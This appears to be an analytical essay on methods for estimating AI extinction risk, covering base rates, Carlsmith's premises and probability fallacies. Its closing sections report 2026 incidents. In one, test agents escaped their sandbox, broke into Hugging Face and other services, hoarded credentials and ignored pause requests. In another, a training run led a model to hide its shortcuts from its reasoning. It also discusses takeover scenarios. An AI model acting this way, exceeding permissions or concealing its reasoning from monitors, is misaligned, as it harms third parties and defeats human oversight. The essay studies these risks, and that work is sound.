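None of these technologies has killed everyone. The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, turns that kind of record into a probability. Suppose every feared technology has the same unknown chance, p, of causing extinction, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of surviving N technologies is (1 − p)^N, so each survival makes high values of p less believable. Averaging over the values of p that remain gives:

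chance that the next one causes extinction = ∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 ÷ (N + 2)

| Feared technologies survived | Calculation | Chance of extinction from the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ÷ 12 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 1 ÷ 52 | 1.9% |
| 500 | 1 ÷ 502 | 0.2% |

Three people could get these three answers without disagreeing about any historical fact. The first might count only technologies that scientists thought could end humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The second might add technologies that people expected to kill millions. The third might also include Andrew Ng's examples, elevators and cars. But nobody who feared elevators thought they would end humanity, and adding irrelevant cases to the list doesn't make it better evidence.

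The rule also has a flaw that makes its answers too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that when N is 0 the rule gives a 50% chance of the event, even if we already have good reason to think it unlikely. The rule would therefore have given the first feared technology a 50% chance of causing extinction. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses a starting assumption that gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. This roughly halves the figures in the table, to 4.5%, 1% and 0.1%. The choice of list matters much more than the starting assumption, because it changes the answer about fortyfold.

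The record also makes some levels of risk hard to believe. If each feared technology had carried a 10% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving ten of them would be 35%, so a list of ten is only weak evidence against Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate for AI. The chance of surviving 50 would be only 0.5%, so a list of 50 would be strong evidence that the risk from feared technologies is, on average, much lower than 10%.

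But AI may not be an average technology. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which inventors blindly draw balls from an urn and a black ball means extinction. This works only if the mix of balls stays the same. If technologies are becoming more powerful, we can't learn enough about later draws from early ones. People worry that AI could make plans and resist being switched off, which no earlier invention could do, but people who feared nuclear weapons could also have said that nothing like them had existed before. Nuclear weapons could also still cause a catastrophe, so we can't yet count them as a safe draw.

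Another option is to count disasters instead of technologies. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of humanity, or about one every 48 years, and attributes none of them to a technology. That is debatable, because industrial weapons made the world wars far deadlier. The record of smaller disasters may also be a poor guide to the risk of extinction. For example, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extends a pattern that fits more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern covers death tolls that span a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation extends it by a further factor of about 10 million.

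### When a more capable species arrives

People worried about AI often prefer another reference class, cases in which a more capable species meets a less capable one. AI Impacts has collected versions of this argument, including Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy over machines much more intelligent than they are. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* compares the two classes. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a base rate of about 0%, but in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, which suggests about 100%. The post calls this exchange "reference class tennis".

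The 100% is as hard to defend as the 0%. One species can replace another by evolving from it rather than killing it off, and many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA because their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. Freitas-Groff looks at other animals instead. About half of megafauna species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, died out in the millennia after humans reached them, though changes in climate may also have contributed.

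However, humans are the only species that did this through intelligence. Other great apes are intelligent too, but Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions they caused. Averaging the megafauna losses across all eight species of great ape lowers his figure from 50% to about 6%, and averaging them across some 450 species of primate lowers it to about 0.1%. He also cites Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. In Noema, Richards and colleagues accept that some species have wiped out less intelligent ones, but object to the idea that this happens naturally.

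The biggest weakness of comparing AI to the humans who hunted mammoths is that people design AI. Developers choose how to train their systems and can test them before release, which should make AI less dangerous than a new predator. But an AI system can copy itself in minutes, which no predator can do. Extinction is also too narrow a measure of the danger. Gorillas still exist, but people decide how much forest they keep, and humanity could similarly lose control of its future.

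Freitas-Groff combines all his reference classes to get a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by AI by 2070, and 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control. He describes the exercise as a rough starting point for further adjustment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI has no reference class. Freitas-Groff's extinction estimates vary too widely to settle on a number, but they make both Jensen Huang's 0% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty look hard to justify from history alone.

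### What survivors can't see

No list of past technological fears could include one that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads people to underestimate the most lethal dangers.

Their example is a volcanic eruption so large that people have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets that each have a 50% chance of such an eruption, 500 would have one on average, and people would survive on 50 of those. Historians comparing records across the 550 inhabited planets would find that only 50, or 9%, had an eruption. The true rate was 5.5 times higher. If nobody could survive an eruption, the historians would find none, however common eruptions were.

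Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people whose ancestors survived for thousands of generations have reason to think deadly eruptions are rare, because frequent ones would probably have ended the line. This lowers their estimate by as much as the missing cases raise it, so the frequency they observe is a fair guide if the record is long enough. To support this, Thomas imagines a Martian who, unlike a human historian, would have been alive to record humanity's extinction. Both know the same facts about eruptions on Earth, so they should give the same estimate.

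The same reasoning applies to technologies. Suppose that either all feared technologies are harmless or each has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If each is that dangerous, the chance of surviving ten is 1 in 1,024, so people who have survived ten should strongly favour the view that they are harmless. Defenders of the shadow can answer that, with enough planets, somebody would survive ten in either case. But our evidence is that this planet survived, which was far more likely if the technologies were harmless. Thomas acknowledges that the part of his argument about how a person's own existence should affect their estimates will be controversial. If he is right, critics may count the technologies humanity has survived as evidence, though the other problems with their lists remain.

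Near misses are useful evidence whichever side is right, because people survive to record them. They show how lethal a type of event is. If an eruption of a certain size had a 90% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving three would be 1 in 1,000, so a species that finds traces of three can conclude that the danger was lower. Ćirković and his co-authors suggest that the Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, may have cut the human population to around 1,000, though more recent archaeological finds have cast doubt on this.

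Near misses are also evidence of dangers that a count of disasters leaves out. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 18%, even though none occurred. The 2% is a guess, and a guess of 0.02% would bring the total down to about 0.2%. A list of near misses therefore helps a little, because judging how close each incident came to war is slightly easier than judging how likely war was overall.

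### The chance that the argument is wrong

People who think a catastrophe is extremely unlikely usually have an argument for its safety, and that argument could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, the possible mistake alone adds a risk of 1 in a million. The total is then about 1,000 times the report's figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error may be too low. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all faced the scrutiny that leading ones do, and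 many flawed papers are never retracted.

Some people feared that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. An influential study of an American collider, the RHIC, put the risk of one possible disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Physicists did make mistakes in assessing the RHIC. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that another team first described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", then changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 after a critic found problems in the analysis.

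Ord and his colleagues also say that the RHIC's safety case relied on Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and still found a risk of less than 1 in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right about survival, this was hardly a flaw, and the paper is wrong about its best example of a mistaken safety argument.

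The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still hold if the earlier ones failed. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays hitting the Earth would already have produced dangerous ones here. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

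*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, so most of the remaining risk must come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. To illustrate, Ord and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and assumed that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was.

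A physicist could reply that there was no good reason to think the risk was higher, either, since a mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless doesn't make the collider more likely to create them. The Earth's survival since the collider began operating in late 2009 doesn't show who was right, because we would expect it to survive whether the risk was 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

For AI, the formula matters most for extreme estimates. It would hardly change an estimate of 10%, but it could raise Yann LeCun's, which is less than 0.01%, considerably. If his reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is, the total is about 0.26%, or 26 times his upper limit. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe, but admits a 30% chance that the argument for it is wrong, should come down to about 71% if the risk would otherwise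 be 5%. The 5% risk in both examples is invented, and a better number would have to come from a base rate or a different argument.

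## Break the imagined catastrophe into steps

Someone without a good base rate can start from the imagined catastrophe and ask what would have to happen first. For example, a story might have a company put an AI system in charge of a country's power stations in 2034. The system has an aim nobody intended, copies itself to computers abroad and cuts off the electricity until governments give in. Listeners may find this convincing or far-fetched, but it's hard to argue about until they separate what the catastrophe requires from what the storyteller added.

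One way to find the steps is to ask whether AI could still take permanent control from humanity without a given part of the story. It could do so in 2041, or through banks instead of power stations, so the year and the power stations are only details. The remaining steps are that somebody builds a system capable of taking control, the system has an unintended aim, people use it anyway, and nobody stops it in time. A sceptic can now say which of these they doubt. For example, Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for energy and chips, which is a reason to think people could stop it.

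### An invasion of Poland

Adding details to a story makes it less probable, but it can make it seem more so. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension. (These are geometric means, which one gets by multiplying n answers together and taking the nth root, so that a few large answers don't dominate.)

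The forecasts can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. If a man has a 10% chance of missing his flight, he can't have a 12% chance of getting a puncture and missing his flight. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate may have been too low. Tversky and Kahneman suggest another explanation, that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening. Someone thinking about AI could make the same mistake by judging how likely a hostile superintelligence would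 be to win, and giving too little thought to whether anyone will build one.

The conjunction fallacy helps critics less than they might hope. A man may be very unlikely to miss his flight because of a puncture and still quite likely to miss it for some other reason. Similarly, a critic who shows that the power station story is improbable has shown little about the chance that AI takes control in some other way.

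Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios lead people to overrate outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, relative to equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the plan has about a 65% chance of failing. This is a reason to doubt both a story in which an AI carries out a long plan to seize power and one in which a company's long plan for keeping AI safe goes smoothly.

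### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made an influential attempt to turn the fear into an argument. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. He set out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability.

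| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Product so far, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 95% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 76% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 30% |
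| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 20% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.5% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For example, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance of AI causing $1 trillion of damage in this way by 2070 if the earlier premises are true. His figures imply an overall chance of about 14%, because those premises might be false.

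He explained each number. He allowed a 20% chance that people would have no strong incentive to build such systems, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do the same work without planning anything. He gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build. He expected developers to have trouble controlling the aims of systems that they select for good behaviour, but he thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems. He also gave only a 40% chance that $1 trillion of damage, or roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, would lead to the loss of human control, since people might well act in time after such a disaster.

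The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't quite fit his premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this didn't include new figures for the separate steps, so readers can't tell from it which estimates had changed.

AI has advanced so much since 2021 that 65% now looks low for the premise about feasibility. Raising it to 95% and leaving the other premises alone gives a result of about 7.5%, as the last column of the table shows. Even certainty that powerful AI will arrive by 2070 would raise the result only to 7.9%, about one and a half times Carlsmith's original figure. Certainty about either of the premises to which he gave 40% would multiply that original figure by 2.5.

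The other estimates may need to change too. Carlsmith noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on controlling the aims of AI systems. If powerful systems arrive much sooner than he expected, researchers will have less time, which is a reason to raise the 40% for the difficulty of building safe ones. But researchers can also learn from the systems that already exist, which may be a reason to lower it. Raising it to 50%, along with the change to 95%, would bring the total to 9.4%.

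A critic can fairly say that these numbers are still intuitions. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the risk with were already worried about it, and that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong.

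But the intuitions are now about smaller questions, and people know something about a few of them, such as whether companies would profit from AI that makes plans. A critic who finds 5% absurd can also say which premise was given too high a probability. To get below 0.1% by changing only one number, they would have to divide it by more than 50. For example, they would have to give less than a 0.8% chance to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build.

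### Steps that make anything look improbable

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave each a probability of 50%, so the chance of getting through all six was 1.6%. By March 2016, when Yudkowsky wrote about this forecast, Trump had got through four. On Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

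Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against Silver's method than Trump's victory alone, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. A candidate who has won four stages is probably more popular than anyone thought, so he has a better chance in the next two. Silver needed to estimate Trump's chances at each stage as if Trump had already won the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky suspects that Silver didn't.

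Treating the steps as independent can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and AI companies are equally likely to turn out careless or careful. Each step has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful, which makes 50% overall. Someone who treats the steps as independent will multiply the four 50% chances together and get about 6%. But all four steps have a 66% chance of happening if the companies are careless and almost no chance if they are careful, so the true figure is about 33%. Once the first step has happened, the companies are probably careless, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 82%.

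People find it hard to adjust their estimates that much. Jason Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes how Philip Tetlock measured how far experts changed their minds after political events surprised them. "Foxes", who drew on many different ideas, moved about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea, moved only 19%. Those experts were responding to real events, and someone who merely imagines that three unlikely things have happened will probably adjust even less before estimating the fourth.

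Long lists cause a separate problem. Most people hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so they tend to give each step a moderate figure. The combined probability then depends on how many steps they list, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps. If every step gets 80%, the product is 33% for five steps, 11% for ten and 1% for 20.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of many steps to reach 0.4%. This was their estimate of the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a much higher bar than being impressive, and they estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Such a small answer could be right, but it would be good to know whether they would have reached it with half as many steps.

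Carlsmith reduced his own argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got nearly the same total as in the longer version. This is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew the earlier answer and was trying to be consistent. A better test would be to give the long version to one group and the short version to another.

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this way, which goes too far. He criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters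 used the method all the time. People who estimate the whole risk at once can also overestimate it by forgetting how many things have to happen first.

### Other routes to the same catastrophe

Multiplying steps gives the probability of only one route to a catastrophe. Carlsmith called his result a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some could happen even if one of his six premises were false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

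Suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19%. Adding the four chances would give 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts some futures more than once.

The routes may not be independent, though. If the same failure of oversight would open all four, and nothing else would open any, the total risk is 5%. Treating related events as independent therefore makes the risk look too low when all of them have to happen, and too high when any one of them is enough. An alarmist can exploit this error by listing many routes, just as a sceptic can by listing many steps. Fourteen independent routes at 5% each would give a 51% chance of catastrophe, but a list of 14 may contain only three or four distinct routes.

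### Probabilities that add up to 164%

Listing the routes to each catastrophe can also change how likely people think it is. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people's judgements of an event's probability depend on its description. People generally judge an event more likely when the description lists specific possibilities, which psychologists call *unpacking*. They might judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. The forecasters in Istanbul made a different mistake, because the question with an invasion added described a different, less likely event.

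Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, against 31% in the first group. The longer list may have improved their judgement by reminding them of illnesses they had overlooked.

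In another of the team's experiments, the judgements were certainly wrong. The researchers told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of them about only one of four possible outcomes. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

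The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students gave the man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay when asked about survival, and a 21% chance of dying during it when asked about death, which adds up to 99%. So people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever a question is about.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes a similar result from scenario exercises. After experts had imagined several possible futures in detail, the probabilities they gave those futures tended to add up to more than 100%. The foxes were especially prone to this, perhaps because they could see how each future might come about. Their open-mindedness helped them change their minds, but it also made them take too many stories seriously.

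Anyone estimating the risk from AI can check for this error by listing all the possible outcomes and making sure the probabilities add up to 100%. *Better forecasting* mentions this rule as part of the training that forecasters received in a tournament. For example, somebody might give these probabilities for 2070:

- Nobody has built AI that could take control: 30%.
- People have built it and have always kept it under control: 55%.
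- It has escaped human control, but not permanently: 25%.
- It has taken control permanently: 20%.

These add up to 130%, so at least one of them is too high. She could divide each by 1.3, which would reduce the last to about 15%. But she may have overestimated some more than others, so it would be better to reconsider each one.

Redelmeier and colleagues also advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. If this forecaster divides permanent AI control into six routes, she should also list six ways people might keep control, such as better tests, an international agreement or a frightening accident that makes companies more careful. Even then, the check can show only that her probabilities are consistent, and someone who gives catastrophe a 99% chance and everything else 1% would also pass it.

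### One survey, several answers

People often disagree about the steps, and how we combine their answers can matter more than the answers themselves. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The survey asked them to assume that somebody invents artificial general intelligence, and it set no deadline for the catastrophe. It also separated AI that escapes human control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

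Bates first averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, which gave an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Asked directly for this chance, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. He then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The results averaged 1.6%.

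A smaller example shows how the same answers can lead to such different results. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. A pessimist gives each step a 99% chance, and an optimist gives each 1%. If we keep each person's answers together, the pessimist's total is 98% and the optimist's is 0.01%. Mixing their answers, as Bates did, adds two more combinations, each with a total of about 1%. We can then take either a simple average of the totals or, like Bates, the geometric mean of their odds.

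| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 49% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 6.6% | 2.6% |

Mixing lowers the result because one low answer makes the total low, and a high answer to the other question can't make up for it. The geometric mean lowers it further because it gives a lot of weight to very small odds. Bates's 1.6% reflects both choices, and there are good objections to each.

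Mixing assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their other answers. But someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to stop, perhaps because they expect it to improve very suddenly. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related. In a reply to a reader, he multiplied each person's own answers instead. The geometric mean rose only to about 2.3%, but the simple average rose from just under 10% to about 17%.

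The objection to the geometric mean is more serious. Suppose half of the patients with a certain symptom have a mild condition with a 0.1% risk of death, and the other half have a dangerous one with a 50% risk. Of 1,000 such patients, about 250 will die, so a new patient whose condition is unknown has a risk of about 25%, the simple average. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 3%. It may be useful for combining the opinions of several forecasters, but it is wrong for someone who is unsure which of several situations they are in.

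Bates describes his 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, so the same reasoning applies to them. In about 5% of those worlds, the chance of catastrophe is 50% or more. Those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, and 2.5% is already more than 1.6%. If we accept the rest of his method, the overall risk is just under 10%.

Treating opinions as possible worlds is also a problem, because the method would have found no uncertainty if all 42 people had given the same answers, even if none of them knew anything about AI. Bates accepts that his figures describe what people interested in AI risk believe, and that the figures will be wrong if those people are.

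Bates's essay still usefully shows how an average can mislead. In about half of his worlds the risk was below 3%, while in a few it was extremely high, so an average of 10% describes hardly any of them. He therefore thinks it matters more to find out whether the risk is low or high than to refine the average. In his survey, the 14 people who called themselves experts differed most from the whole group on whether an AI that had gained the power to do great damage would disempower humanity. The experts put the chance at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the whole group. He concludes that research on whether people could contain such a system would do the most to show which kind of world we are in.

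## Check which steps have been observed

In September 2026, Jensen Huang said that fears of AI ending humanity were "not grounded on science". Two months earlier, AI agents under test at OpenAI had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's computers. The break-in is evidence about some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, though it doesn't show that one is likely. To judge that, we would also need to know what barriers remain and whether AI will keep getting closer to overcoming them.

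Four steps, close to Carlsmith's premises, are enough for this check: AI becomes capable enough to take control, it acts on aims its makers didn't intend, it hides this or resists correction, and people fail to stop it.

Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which have reasons both to play down their failures and to make their products sound powerful. The July break-in is better supported than most. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation.

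### Is AI capable enough?

In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to matching an ordinary technician at AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Staff probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length may be lower.

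These agents haven't clearly set off the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some parts of the work. But OpenAI says that AI is speeding up its research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Both companies could be right, because even if agents did half of a project instantly, people would still have to do the other half, and the project would go only twice as fast.

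Hacking is a more direct route to power than research. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing over $100 million to secure critical software. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, recounts sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and that its launch caused no disaster. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a large and real jump in Mythos's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It couldn't tell whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws in practice, because reports of flaws had risen sharply but so had spending on the search for them.

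The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks. But AISI couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. The July break-in partly answers this question, because the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers at a working company. Their skill evidently carries over from simulations to some real targets, though a company that hosts AI models may be much easier to break into than an army.

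The best models still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

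An agent that gets each step of a plan right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. That would be a serious obstacle to a secret plan, in which one mistake might give the agent away. It matters much less in a break-in, where an agent can usually try again after many failures. How reassuring these mistakes are therefore depends on the kind of catastrophe.

Nobody has seen an AI system maintain its own power supply and chip factories, or win a long struggle against people trying to stop it. Current systems have some of the abilities a takeover would require, but the claim that they will acquire the rest is a forecast.

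### Has it acted on aims its makers didn't intend?

A system's aim, in the sense that matters here, is whatever its actions tend towards. It doesn't have to want anything.

In the July test, OpenAI asked its agents to break into pieces of software and retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another. They did both, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. They reached Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but then reminded itself that the goal was to find a solution.

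The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so most of the trouble came from agents that were stuck and wouldn't give up. Most agents had already gotten the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they found it. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after that, which didn't improve their scores.

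OpenAI compares this to the boat that went round in circles collecting points, but the boat had no way to leave its game. Some of the July agents also stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, because access to more computers helps with almost any aim. But the agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, so the group wasn't a single mind with a plan.

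A sceptic can object that OpenAI had told these agents to hack something and had reduced their usual safeguards, so although they exceeded their instructions, this tells us little about agents given other kinds of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* mentions that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations, but those happened during evaluations too. OpenAI has reported further incidents in outside evaluators' tests, and says the conditions there did not reflect ordinary deployment.

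One experiment answers part of this objection. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) reports that the safety company Trajectory Labs asked roughly 40 agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to questions that didn't exist. The agents tried to get into a real organisation's website and persisted when people blocked them. The task didn't call for hacking, and Google's standard safeguards were on. But the researchers had told the agents never to stop or give up, which most users wouldn't do.

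Developers can reduce this sort of misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although the training cases were quite unlike the test. When the researchers instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on it but no better in separate audits. Good behaviour can therefore spread to new situations, but a developer can't tell from a good test score alone whether it has.

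The July incident should change someone's mind only modestly about far more powerful systems, because an agent that breaks rules to pass a test has an unintended aim but isn't trying to rule people. For example, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that such systems will have dangerous unintended aims. She might expect a 90% chance of seeing today's agents cheat like this if the powerful systems will have such aims, and a 60% chance even if they won't, because today's training methods are crude and developers may fix them. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and her estimate rises to 60%.

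### Has it hidden this or resisted correction?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the models are doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this accidentally went wrong in a Google training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

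During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who counted only the words would have thought the model was cheating much less. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the accidental penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

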